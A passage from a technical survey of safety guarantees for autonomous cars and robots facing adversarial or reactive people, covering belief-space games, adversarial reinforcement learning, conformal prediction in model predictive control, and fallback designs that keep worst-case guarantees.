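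A small calculation shows how an opponent can control what the car believes. Let $v$ be the person's speed in the Segway's direction of travel. Pedestrian speeds run from −2 to 2 and Segway speeds from 0 to 8, with midpoints of 0 and 4. Hu and colleagues' car expects each type to move at about its midpoint, with a bell-curve spread. If the spread is 2 metres per second for both types, Bayes' rule gives

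$$\frac{b_{t+1}(\text{pedestrian})}{b_{t+1}(\text{Segway})} = e^{\,2-v}\ \frac{b_t(\text{pedestrian})}{b_t(\text{Segway})}.$$

A person who crosses at exactly 2 metres per second leaves the odds between the two types unchanged, however long the car observes them. The car must keep guarding against both types, which makes it more cautious but does not endanger it.

The dangerous case is a Segway rider who starts slowly. If the odds start even and the rider moves at 1 metre per second for two steps, the probability of a Segway falls to 12%. With a threshold of 20%, the filter drops the Segway type and assumes a top speed of 2 metres per second. The rider then accelerates to 8 metres per second. A single observation raises the probability of a Segway to 98%, but the car had already chosen its last input on the assumption that nobody could move that fast.

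The Inference Hypothesis assumes that this sequence does not occur. Hu and colleagues describe the restriction as inferential rather than causal, since nothing physically stops the rider from accelerating. They suggest choosing $\epsilon$ by testing the learning algorithm on a large dataset. But the people in a dataset were not trying to deceive this car, so the tests may overstate how reliable its inferences are against someone who is. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero removes the problem because the filter then guards against every listed type at all times, but the belief no longer makes it less conservative.

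### Breaking the Inference Hypothesis

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of breaking the hypothesis in a simplified version of the crossing. This version had five state variables, few enough to solve the Isaacs equation accurately on a grid. They ran 1,000 trials with each planner. The threshold was 0.2, and the opponent that broke the hypothesis could use actions from types with probabilities as low as 0.05.

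| Planner guards against | Failures, hypothesis holds (%) | Failures, hypothesis broken (%) | Mean time to finish, hypothesis holds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type only | 11 | 16.4 | 4.49 |
| Types not yet ruled out | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.20 |
| Every type | 0 | 0 | 6.27 |
| Belief-space game | 0 | 3.3 | 4.73 |

While the opponent behaved as hypothesized, the belief-space planner was as safe as the worst-case planner and about 25% faster. When the opponent deviated from the hypothesis, only the worst-case planner had no failures.

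The full version has 18 state variables: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities of the types and nine for the probabilities of possible destinations. A grid cannot cover that many, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution. They also trained an adversary and tested it both with its controls restricted to the learned set and without that restriction. The unfinished runs in the table include both failures and runs that took more than 10 seconds.

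| Opponent | Belief-space failures (%) | Worst-case failures (%) | Belief-space unfinished (%) | Worst-case unfinished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary confined to the learned set | 5.7 | 22.3 | 5.9 | 84.6 |
| The same adversary, unconfined | 36.4 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 84.4 |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 1.0 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 81.2 |
| Person walking to a goal, with noise | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 54.5 |

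Against an ordinary pedestrian or a confined adversary, the belief-space policy was safer than the worst-case policy and far more likely to finish. Removing the adversary's confinement raised the belief-space policy's failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%, more than four times the worst-case policy's rate.

The worst-case policy failed more often against the confined adversary than against the unconfined one, even though the unconfined adversary could have made all the same moves. The unconfined adversary was therefore not the worst possible opponent for that policy, which shows how rough the neural approximation is. Hu and colleagues state that they cannot offer a theoretical guarantee once reinforcement learning replaces the exact solution.

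A violation does not always cause a crash. In another run, the car initially assigned a 92% probability to the person not crossing, and the person then made an abrupt move that the hypothesis excluded. The belief-space policy updated its belief in time to recover and cross safely. A planner that had permanently ruled out the other destinations hit the person, and the worst-case policy stopped and never got through.

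An opponent can also exploit the learner by shifting the learned set while staying inside it. Hu and colleagues replaced the list of types with Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for another car. The learned set allowed the other car to deviate from each sufficiently likely prediction by up to 2 metres per second squared and 0.1 radians of steering. A trained adversary used small deviations to shift the predictions towards the path it needed to intercept the ego car, and each shift allowed the next. A planner that only replanned with the newest predictions failed every test against this adversary. The belief-space policy, whose training included such shifts, got through the intersection safely in the runs that Hu and colleagues show, though they acknowledge that their main test of this version covers a single intersection.

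### A certificate against one opponent

The neural version has no proof, so Hu (2026) set out to certify it statistically in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, using the same 18-dimensional crossing. In 1,000 trials against a trained adversary, the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% and completed 99.8%. A filter trained the same way but without beliefs was safe in 77.7% and completed 37.6%. The adversary had learned to keep the car's belief close to uniform, so the car could not identify the adversary's type in time.

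These safety rates match the 2023 rates for the adversary confined to the learned set. The completion rates evidently count any run that did not time out, since 5.7% of the belief-space runs were unsafe. When failures are counted as unfinished, as they were in 2023, 94.1% of runs with the belief-space filter reached the goal safely, compared with 15.4% for the other filter.

To certify the filter, Hu drew 20,000 random starting states from the region that the neural network rated safe, and simulated 10 seconds from each against a fixed adversarial policy. The number of failures gives an upper bound on the true failure rate, by the same calculation as for the sealed controllers at the start. There were 438 failures, which certifies with 99.999% confidence that at least 97.34% of such runs are safe.

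Most of the failures followed a wrong inference. The opponent's action fell outside the learned set in 475 runs, and 338 of those (about 71%) were unsafe. Of the 19,525 runs in which the Inference Hypothesis held, only 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe. A designer could raise the certified level by starting only from states with a larger predicted margin, but this would exclude many states in which the filter works well. Requiring a margin of 0.7 instead of 0.1 raised the level only to 98.7%.

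Hu instead excluded the states in which inference was likely to fail. A classifier trained on a million simulated starting states predicted whether the opponent would stay inside the learned set for the whole run. In a separate test, it rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%. Hu calls the states it accepts the trusted inference region. Another 20,000 runs from this region produced 107 failures, which certified a success rate of at least 99.21%. Inference was wrong in 101 of the failures, so better inference could prevent nearly all of them.

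On the road, the car would check once at the start of an encounter whether its state and belief lie in the trusted region. If not, it would hand control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter. For an encounter longer than 10 seconds, it can repeat the check.

The certificate's bound applies only to new starting states against the opponent policy used in the simulations, because the starting states were drawn at random but every run used that same policy. The bound does not limit how many runs fail against an opponent with another strategy. The calculation also assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, which is doubtful when the opponent reacts to them.

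Hu says that the guarantee is distributional rather than worst-case, but argues that testing against a highly exploitative opponent is still useful because less aggressive opponents usually cause fewer failures. This is reasonable for ordinary pedestrians, who caused very few failures in the 2023 trials, but less reassuring for an opponent that adapts. In the certification runs, the adversary left the learned set only 2.4% of the time. The unconfined adversary of 2023 made the belief-space policy fail in more than a third of runs, although those runs were not restricted to starting states in a region already rated as safe. An opponent that knew about the check could also behave innocently until the car had accepted the encounter.

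### Training against an adversary

Engineers who cannot solve the safety game exactly often train two neural networks to play it against each other. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues, made this method popular. One network controls a simulated robot, and the other pushes the robot and earns a reward when the robot does badly. The networks take turns training, each improving while the other stays fixed. The adversary produces difficult examples that random pushes seldom would. It has to keep learning, because a controller trained against an unchanging adversary would adapt to that adversary alone. The resulting controllers coped better with changes in mass and friction than controllers trained without an adversary.

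A trained adversary can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the smallest safety margin when the controller follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows strategy $\sigma$. For the strategy $\hat\sigma$ that training happened to find,

$$J(\pi,\hat\sigma) \ \ge\ \min_{\sigma} J(\pi,\sigma).$$

The measured margin is therefore at least as large as the true worst-case margin, and may be much larger. A worst-case guarantee needs a lower bound on the margin that holds against every opponent strategy, which the tube in robust MPC provides.

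The training itself can also fail. Pinto and colleagues noticed that too strong an adversary makes learning unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this happens even in a linear system with a single state. In their example,

$$x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x_t,$$

where the controller chooses $K$ and the adversary chooses $L$. The state shrinks towards zero only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. The controller tries to minimise the total of $(1 + K^2 - 2.07L^2)\,x_t^2$ over all steps, and the adversary tries to maximise it. The adversary has no hard limit, but the last term charges it for pushing hard.

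Suppose training starts with $K = -4.6$ and no adversary. The bracket is 0.63, so the system is stable. The adversary then trains against this fixed controller and raises $L$. Once $L$ passes about 2.47, the bracket exceeds 1 and the state grows without limit. The adversary has no best attack, so training breaks down.

A more robust start at $K = -6.6$ survives this stage. The adversary settles at $L = -2.56$, which makes the bracket about −0.65. But when the controller then trains against this fixed attack, the cost of each step is about $(K^2 - 12.6)\,x_t^2$, which is negative when $K$ is between −3.55 and 3.55. In that range a larger state lowers the controller's cost, because it increases the penalty on the adversary's pushes. Training therefore moves $K$ towards −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

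Zhang and colleagues prove that a different schedule works, in which the adversary finds its best response from scratch after every small change to the controller. If the first controller is robustly stable, every later one is too, and the process converges to the optimum. They find a suitable first controller with methods from robust control, so in this case adversarial training depends on the older theory for its starting point.

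The available proofs are weaker for neural networks. *MAGICS* (2024) trains a controller and an adversary on a version of the Isaacs equation and proves that the training converges locally. Like the local result of Oh and colleagues, this result does not cover an adversary with a very different strategy.

### Using the trained players in a filter

A designer can still get a proof by checking what training produces. In *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022), a fallback policy trains against an adversary while a leaderboard keeps the strongest versions of both. A filter checks the fallback policy each time the main controller proposes an action. It simulates that action followed by the fallback policy, and surrounds the simulated path with forward reachable sets that cover every disturbance within the bound. It passes the action only if none of these sets touches an obstacle or breaks another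 limit.

This resembles the backup plan of a predictive safety filter, except that a learned policy supplies it. If training has missed an important attack, the reachable sets will usually be too large to pass the check, so the filter loses performance rather than safety. Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a car model with five state variables, for which they could also compute an exact solution. The filter with reachable sets was safe in every test, while filters that relied directly on the learned value or on one simulated game occasionally failed.

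Reachable sets are hard to compute for a robot with many joints, so *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) simulates the game instead. At every step, the filter simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then following its fallback policy while the learned adversary attacks. If the robot loses, the filter blocks the action. Nguyen and colleagues applied the filter to a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, and it kept two real robots upright when people tugged them and when the robots walked on terrain missing from the model.

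The simulated game tests an action against only one of the attacks the bound allows. If the learned adversary is good, that attack is probably close to the worst, but an action that passes may still fail against another. The reachable sets in *ISAACS*, by contrast, cover every disturbance up to the bound.

### Adversaries inside a learned world model

For a robot that relies on cameras, it may be unclear what the adversary should be allowed to do. The robot's world model predicts an abstract latent state, and a small change in that state may not correspond to anything physically possible. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let an adversary alter the model's predictions, but only if each altered prediction stays statistically close to the original and resembles states from the training data. They set both limits using conformal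 prediction on recorded runs.

The size of this set matters a great deal. Seo and Bajcsy tested this on a simulated car whose true safe states they could calculate.

| Set available to the adversary | Unsafe states rated safe (%) | Safe states rated unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Half the calibrated radius | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7 | 73.3 |
| No check against training data | 0.0 | 75.9 |

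When the set was too small, the adversary could not reproduce disturbances that really occurred. A set that was too large let the adversary exploit errors in the world model, which made nearly every action look dangerous.

Within a well-chosen set of possible outcomes, a trained adversary was better than random sampling at finding bad ones. When a simulated robot arm had to slide one block onto another, a learned policy failed in 54% of runs without a filter, 50% with a filter that considered the worst of ten sampled predictions, and 19% with an adversarially trained filter. When a real robot arm served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, it failed in 44% of runs with an ordinary filter and 13% with the adversarially trained one. Seo and Bajcsy note that the benefit depends on the real outcome lying inside the calibrated set.

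### Playing to win

In competitive games, an opponent can also exploit a cautious controller without trying to cause a crash. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's exploitability as the difference between the value of the game and the policy's result against its worst-case opponent. If exploitability is zero, no opponent can gain by studying the policy.

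A theorem shows that a safety filter need not make a policy exploitable. It assumes that both players have perfect filters, which pass every safe action unchanged and replace every unsafe one. If two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, they are also in equilibrium in the original game when both players may use only safe strategies. Any better safe strategy would pass through the filter unchanged, so it was already available in the filtered game. The theorem does not cover filters with errors or opponents willing to take unsafe actions to win.

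Wu and colleagues tested the idea on four-legged robots that raced to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The team first used *MAGICS* to train a filter against an adversary, then trained the playing policy with the filter in place. Against this policy, the strongest opponent's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For policies trained by eight other methods, the gap was 54 to 75 points. Four of those methods added the same filter only after training, which made their policies safer but hardly improved their win rates, because the policies kept selecting moves that the filter had to block.

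The 11-point figure is a lower limit on the policy's exploitability, because the opponents came from a fixed pool of trained policies and a stronger opponent may exist outside it. Even with the filter, the robot avoided safety violations in only 90.0% of simulated games. Against a human opponent, whose tactics it had not met in training, it avoided them in eight of ten trials as the attacker and nine of ten as the defender.

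## Do statistical guarantees hold when other agents react to the controller?

Many engineers settle for a probabilistic guarantee based on how people usually behave, because most people that a car or robot meets are not trying to exploit its controller. But these people still react to the machine. For example, a pedestrian may wait for a car that keeps its speed and step out in front of one that slows down. Pedestrian data therefore depend on how the car was driving when engineers collected them.

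### Turning past errors into a safe distance

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) puts conformal prediction inside MPC. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and the planner keeps far enough from the predicted position to cover the network's likely error.

Suppose a car has recordings of 19 pedestrians that the network did not see in training. For each one, an engineer measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions one second ahead. Sorted from smallest to largest, the 18th error is 0.7 metres. If a new pedestrian behaves like the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 18th recorded error only if it takes one of the last two places, which has a probability of at most 10%. If the car has to stay 0.5 metres from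 the pedestrian, planning to stay 1.2 metres from the predicted position will therefore be enough at least 90% of the time.

For a run of $T$ steps, Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the steps, as Nath and colleagues do for models learned from images. This gives an error bound $C_{\tau|t}$ for each prediction made at time $t$ about time $\tau$. The planner then requires

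$$\|x_\tau - \hat y_{\tau|t}\| \ \ge\ d + C_{\tau|t},$$

where $x_\tau$ is the ego's planned position, $\hat y_{\tau|t}$ is the pedestrian's predicted position and $d$ is the required distance. This is constraint tightening with a margin taken from data. If the planning problem has a solution at every step, the ego keeps its distance throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem assumes that these solutions exist. A later scheme, *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), adds recursive feasibility for tasks of fixed length.

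Lindemann and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians. The car kept its distance in 99 of 100 runs, above the 95% target. The theorem does not fully cover this test, because the planner could relax the distance when it found no other solution. The error bounds also accounted for only 30 of the run's 60 steps, because recordings were scarce. With all 60 steps, each bound would have been the largest of the 1,500 recorded errors.

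### How the plan changes the data

The ranking argument holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that the controlled agent's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it can fail when a robot gets too close to someone.

Suppose the 19 recordings come from a car that passed everyone at a distance of 3 metres, and the pedestrians kept walking. The new planner passes at 1.2 metres, and some pedestrians now jump aside by 1.5 metres, more than twice the error bound of 0.7. The engineer can record these reactions and calibrate again, which might raise the distance to 2 metres. The new bound is then wrong too, because each calibration describes reactions to the previous plan, and fewer people jump aside at 2 metres.

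People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the ego. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the causes, and uses robust conformal prediction inside MPC. Robust conformal prediction widens the error bound so that it holds for every distribution within some distance of the recorded one, and the engineer has to decide how large a change to allow for. When the ego's own plan causes the change, the engineer can try to calculate its size.

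### Adding the effect of the next plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this in a series of episodes. In episode $j$, the planner chooses a sequence of inputs $\pi_j$ that keeps the ego clear of a tube of radius $r_j$ around the other agent's predicted path. The ego carries out this plan many times. From the recorded errors, conformal prediction gives $q_j$, the radius that contains the other agent's path with the chosen probability. The radius for the next plan is

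$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where the last factor is the largest change in the input at any step. The constant $\beta_T$ is the furthest that the other agent's path can shift per unit of that change. A pedestrian who stayed within $q_j$ of the prediction under the old plan must therefore stay within $r_{j+1}$ under the new one.

To calculate $\beta_T$, an engineer must know how strongly each agent's next state can depend on everything that affects it:

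$$\beta_T = S(L_{Yy})\,\bigl[\,L_{Yu} + L_{Yx}\,L_{Xu}\,S(L_{Xx})\,\bigr], \qquad S(a) = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}.$$

Each $L$ is a maximum rate of change. $L_{Xx}$ and $L_{Xu}$ describe how the ego's next state depends on its current state and input. $L_{Yy}$, $L_{Yx}$ and $L_{Yu}$ describe how the other agent's next state depends on its own state, the ego's state and the ego's input.

The result grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose a car chooses its velocity every tenth of a second, and a pedestrian changes velocity by at most 0.5 metres per second for every metre of change in their position relative to the car. If the new plan changes the car's velocity by 0.1 metres per second, the formula adds 6 centimetres to the radius for a one-second plan but 5.2 metres for a five-second plan, even though the change shifts the car's position by only half a metre in five seconds.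 Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be overly conservative and suggest estimating $\beta_T$ from trials with different radii. This estimate has some probability of being too low, which reduces the confidence in the guarantee.

The formula for $r_{j+1}$ also depends on the next plan, which the planner cannot compute until it knows $r_{j+1}$. A search can find a radius that fits. A quicker solution is available if the plan's inputs change by at most $L_U$ per metre of change in the radius. With $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$ below 1, the next radius is

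$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} \qquad \text{whenever } q_j \le r_j.$$

For example, suppose the first radius is 2 metres, the recordings give $q_0 = 0.8$ metres and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The next radius is 1.04 metres, because reducing the radius by 0.96 metres can shift the pedestrian's path by at most $0.25 \times 0.96 = 0.24$ metres, and $0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04$.

The radius converges if $\kappa$ is below one third and some radius exactly matches the errors it produces. Apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the distance to that radius by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which is two thirds when $\kappa$ is 0.25. The safety guarantee does not require convergence. If the planner finds a new plan, that plan is safe in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs, with confidence $1-\delta$ over the recordings. This confidence applies to each update separately, so 95% confidence in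 each update does not give 95% confidence that 20 successive updates are all valid.

The method must start from a radius already known to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough for any plan the ego may use, so the first episode can be almost as cautious as a worst-case plan. The ego also follows a fixed list of inputs during each run, so it loses the benefit of replanning. In one of Lindemann and colleagues' simulations, replanning reduced the average cost from 414 to 367.

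### What the experiments found

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that deliberately ignored this reaction. They ran each plan 1,000 times and aimed to keep the pedestrian inside the predicted tube in 90% of runs. With the correction, the tube's radius settled at about 0.78 metres and met the target. When they recalibrated without the correction, the share of paths inside the tube fell almost to zero in the early episodes, then recovered as the plan stopped changing. A tube with a radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once without the pedestrian's reaction, also contained almost none of the paths. A path outside the tube is a wrong prediction and does not imply a collision. These failures may overstate the danger, because this pedestrian always moves away from the car.

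In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five episodes, and the drone's score rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. The radius settled even though $\kappa$ was 0.6, which is too high for the convergence theorem to apply. The flights are weak evidence about safety, because every method, including those without the correction, avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training.

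The correction makes two further assumptions about the other agent. The first is that its reactions change gradually as the ego's plan changes. However, a driver at a junction either yields or goes, and a tiny change in the ego's speed may change that decision. No finite $\beta_T$ covers such a jump. The second is that the agent reacts to a given plan the same way in every episode. A driver who learns that the ego always gives way may start to push in, so recordings from earlier episodes no longer describe that driver.

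*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the correction to feedback controllers, again assuming a bound on how much a policy change can increase the error. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends it to teams of cooperating robots, whose errors may depend on one another. The requirement for a team can be, for example, that at least four of its five robots track a target accurately throughout a mission.

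*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does not need a bound on people's reactions. It uses data from a safe policy that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. For each action, the method can compute the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's. It limits this ratio and calibrates the limit on the existing data. The guarantee applies to a population of deployments, and the limit may need recalibration if the situations change. Because the method relies on this ratio, it cannot support actions that the safe policy never takes.

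### Recalibrating until the data stop changing

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, look for a plan that reproduces the data the engineer used to calibrate it. The ego vehicle drives with its current margins, records everyone's paths, calculates new margins, and adjusts its current margins most of the way towards the new ones. It repeats this until the margins hardly change.

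The convergence theorem assumes that small changes in the margins cause only small changes in the distribution of paths. Let $L_{MPC}$ be the largest change in that distribution per unit change in the margins, and $L_{CP}$ the largest change in the margins per unit change in the distribution. If $L_{MPC}L_{CP}$ is below 1, each round brings any two distributions closer together, and the process converges to a single stable distribution. The probabilistic guarantee holds only at that distribution. The process starts with no margins, and in the two-agent test a controller without margins had collisions in 43% of runs, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

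The next table compares a single calibration with the repeated process, which also retrained the predictor in each round. Both had the same total number of recordings. A prediction counts as missed when the other agent's actual position falls outside the predicted region, and a successful run reaches the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Agents | Method | Missed predictions (%) | Permitted (%) | Collisions (%) | Success (%) |
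|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | 90.5 |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 97.0 |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 40.4 | 10 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1 | 10 | 0 | 97.0 |

With two agents, the single calibration made the ego agent too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three agents, the calibration missed four times as many predictions as permitted. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an old calibration will err on the side of caution when people react to the controller.

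The margins can also appear to converge when they have not. In the three-agent test, Binny and Dixit ran the process without retraining the predictor. The margins seemed to settle after four rounds but later began to change again. A rule that stops the process when the margins hardly change would have stopped it too early, although the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

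*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) includes the other driver's reactions in the plan. It assumes that the driver always follows one of a few known control laws, such as braking or driving on, and chooses among them at random, with probabilities that depend on both vehicles' positions and speeds. The ego vehicle learns these probabilities from independent samples.

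Because the estimate $\hat p$ may be wrong, the planner considers every set of probabilities $p$ close enough to it:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) \le \sqrt{r}, \qquad r = \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}\left(2+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}\right).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two distributions, $n$ is the number of samples, $B$ and $R$ limit the size of the model's inputs and parameters, and $\alpha$ is a chosen failure probability. The planner, called distributionally robust MPC, minimises the expected cost and limits the collision probability under the worst distribution in this set. With few samples, the set is large and the planner behaves more like robust MPC. As samples accumulate, it approaches a planner given the true probabilities.

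In the simulation, the ego and a human driver both start 15 metres from a crossing at 20 kilometres per hour. The limit on the probability of coming too close is 10%. Börve and colleagues calculated these results from the true probabilities:

| Planner | Ego crosses first (%) | Too close (%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 1.7 | 0 | 188.6 |
| Learned, 1,000 samples | 50.0 | About 0 | 45.3 |
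| Learned, 1 million samples | 50.3 | 0.1 | 30.5 |
| Learned, 1 billion samples | 55.9 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| True probabilities known | 58.8 | 2.9 | 18.9 |

Robust MPC almost never goes first, even though it guards against only the two known control laws, not everything a driver could physically do. A thousand samples are enough to remove most of this caution with almost no measured risk.

The formal guarantee needs far more data. Börve and colleagues prove that the true probabilities lie in the set with probability at least $(1-\sqrt r)(1-\alpha)$. With the constants from their simulation, $r$ exceeds 1 at 1,000 samples, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that sample size. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the lower bound is about 67% with a million samples and 90% with a billion. They suspect that their bounds are too conservative, and leave recursive feasibility and a proof of probabilistic constraint satisfaction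 to future work.

### Violations that become rarer

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) trains a controller against an explicit adversary. The learning algorithm chooses both players' policies in each episode, observes both players' actions, and improves its model of how the system responds. The adversary's policy must change gradually with the state.

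Their guarantee concerns totals over $T$ training episodes. The regret $R_T$ adds up how much worse each policy does against its worst adversary than the best policy would do against its own. The total violation is

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\bigl(0,\ b - J_t\bigr),$$

where $J_t$ is the expected safety score in episode $t$ and $b$ is the required score. A good episode cannot cancel a bad one. Ganguly and colleagues prove that both totals grow more slowly than $T$ when the model is easy enough to learn, so the average violation per episode approaches zero.

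This guarantee provides little information about any particular run. If $V_T$ equaled $\sqrt T$, the total violation would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but violations could continue indefinitely. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If that factor doubled at every step, 50 steps would multiply the bound by about $10^{15}$.

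The experiments used two standard simulations, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum. On the cart, the controller approached a score of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its safety cost below the limit of 30. An earlier algorithm without a safety constraint scored slightly lower, and its safety cost stayed above the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On the pendulum, the earlier algorithm scored higher than the controller but remained unsafe.

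### What 99% means over many runs

Suppose a car has a valid guarantee that each encounter with a pedestrian is safe with probability at least 99%. If it has 20 encounters a day, the guarantee allows 73 violations a year. A fleet of 1,000 cars could have 73,000. A violation may mean only that the car passed closer than the required distance, and the real rate may be lower. But without other evidence, someone deciding whether to allow the fleet on the road can rely only on the guaranteed rate.

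The 99% is also an average over situations, so a controller can meet it by being safe in every ordinary encounter and failing half the time in the 2% that are unusual. This may be acceptable if the unusual encounters occur by chance, but an opponent that can cause them will make the car fail far more often than 1% of the time.

Defenders of statistical guarantees reply that a worst-case plan may be useless. Lindemann and colleagues mention the robot freezing problem, in which a robot stops because its predictions leave no safe way forward. The robust planner at Börve and colleagues' crossing shows a milder form of this problem. A worst-case guarantee also relies on a bound that is often only an assumption that people will behave well. Conformal prediction needs no such bound, and engineers can check its stated error rate against new recordings. Binny and Dixit did this and found that 40%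 of predictions missed, instead of the stated 10%.

This is a good argument for a delivery robot that moves at walking pace among ordinary pedestrians, where a violation usually means passing someone awkwardly. It is weaker for a fast car, because establishing a low enough failure rate takes so much data. Under Cherenson and Panagou's condition, an engineer needs at least 459 independent runs to establish a 99% guarantee with 99% confidence. Lindemann and colleagues' method would need about 50 million recordings to achieve a failure probability of one in a million over a 50-step run. If people react to the car, those recordings describe their response to one plan, so a new plan requires either new recordings or a proven bound on how much their behaviour will change.

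## Which designs keep a worst-case guarantee while using a learned opponent model?

A planner can use a learned prediction of an opponent without proving it correct, as long as it uses the prediction only to choose among actions that are already safe against everything the opponent could do. The two-model design for machines with unknown dynamics follows the same rule, since its learned model affects only the cost function. With an opponent, the safety constraint has to cover the opponent's whole admissible control set.

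### Why a wrong prediction does no harm

Let $D$ be the opponent's admissible control set and $\Omega$ a robust invariant set that lies within the safety limits. Let $\pi_s$ be a fallback policy that keeps the state in $\Omega$ for every opponent action in $D$. At each step, a planner proposes an input $\hat u$, using any opponent model it likes. The controller then applies

$$u = \begin{cases} \hat u & \text{if } f(x,\hat u,d)\in\Omega \text{ for every } d\in D,\\ \pi_s(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

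Suppose the state is in $\Omega$ now. If the controller applies $\hat u$, the next state is in $\Omega$ because the controller has checked this for every $d$. If it applies the fallback, the next state is in $\Omega$ by the definition of $\pi_s$. The same argument applies at every later step, so the state never leaves $\Omega$. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) states this result for any planner. The proof does not use the opponent model, so the guarantee holds even if that model is a neural network whose predictions are always wrong.

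The proof requires that $D$ contain everything the opponent does and that the system start inside $\Omega$. For the fallback to work on the real machine, $f$ must also describe the machine correctly, and the brakes must deliver what the plan assumes.

In the earlier car-following example, this rule would keep the follower at least the worst-case gap of 33.75 metres behind the leader, whatever it had learned about the leader. The learned model can still help at larger gaps, for example by predicting that the leader will slow for a bend, so the follower can ease off early and save fuel. The planner by Yang and colleagues does not follow the rule, because its safety trajectory avoids only what the learned sets predict.

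### Following the likely plan while a backup exists

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich et al., 2020) uses two planners to apply the rule to motorway driving. The first plans an efficient path around the likely movements of other cars and accepts a small probability of coming too close to them. The second searches for an escape that is safe in the worst case, starting from the state the car would reach after the first input of that path.

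If the second planner finds an escape, the car applies the first input of the efficient path and stores the escape as its backup. If the first planner finds no path, the car follows a worst-case plan from its current state. If the second planner finds nothing, the car applies the next input of the backup it stored earlier. That backup is still valid because it allowed for everything the other cars could do in the meantime. It ends with the car driving straight in its lane with enough room to brake to a stop. Recursive feasibility follows by induction, much as it does with the shifted plan.

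The first planner here used a simple statistical model of other drivers, but Brüdigam and colleagues note that other planners can replace it. The same proof would cover a planner that uses a learned model. The proof assumes that the other drivers obey the traffic rules and cannot brake harder than the ego vehicle. In the simulations, the bound also limited their sideways acceleration to 0.4 metres per second squared, which moves a car only 0.8 metres sideways during the two-second plan, so a sudden swerve would exceed this bound.

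Brüdigam and colleagues compared the planners on a simulated three-lane motorway with five other cars. In the emergency scenario, one car braked to a halt, a second swerved into the middle lane to avoid it, and a third slowed down. The cost function penalises harsh inputs and departures from the desired speed.

| Planner | Cost in ordinary traffic | Cost in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Likely behaviour only | 11 | Collision |
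| Worst case only | 40,300 | 42,800 |
| Combined | 11 | 33,400 |

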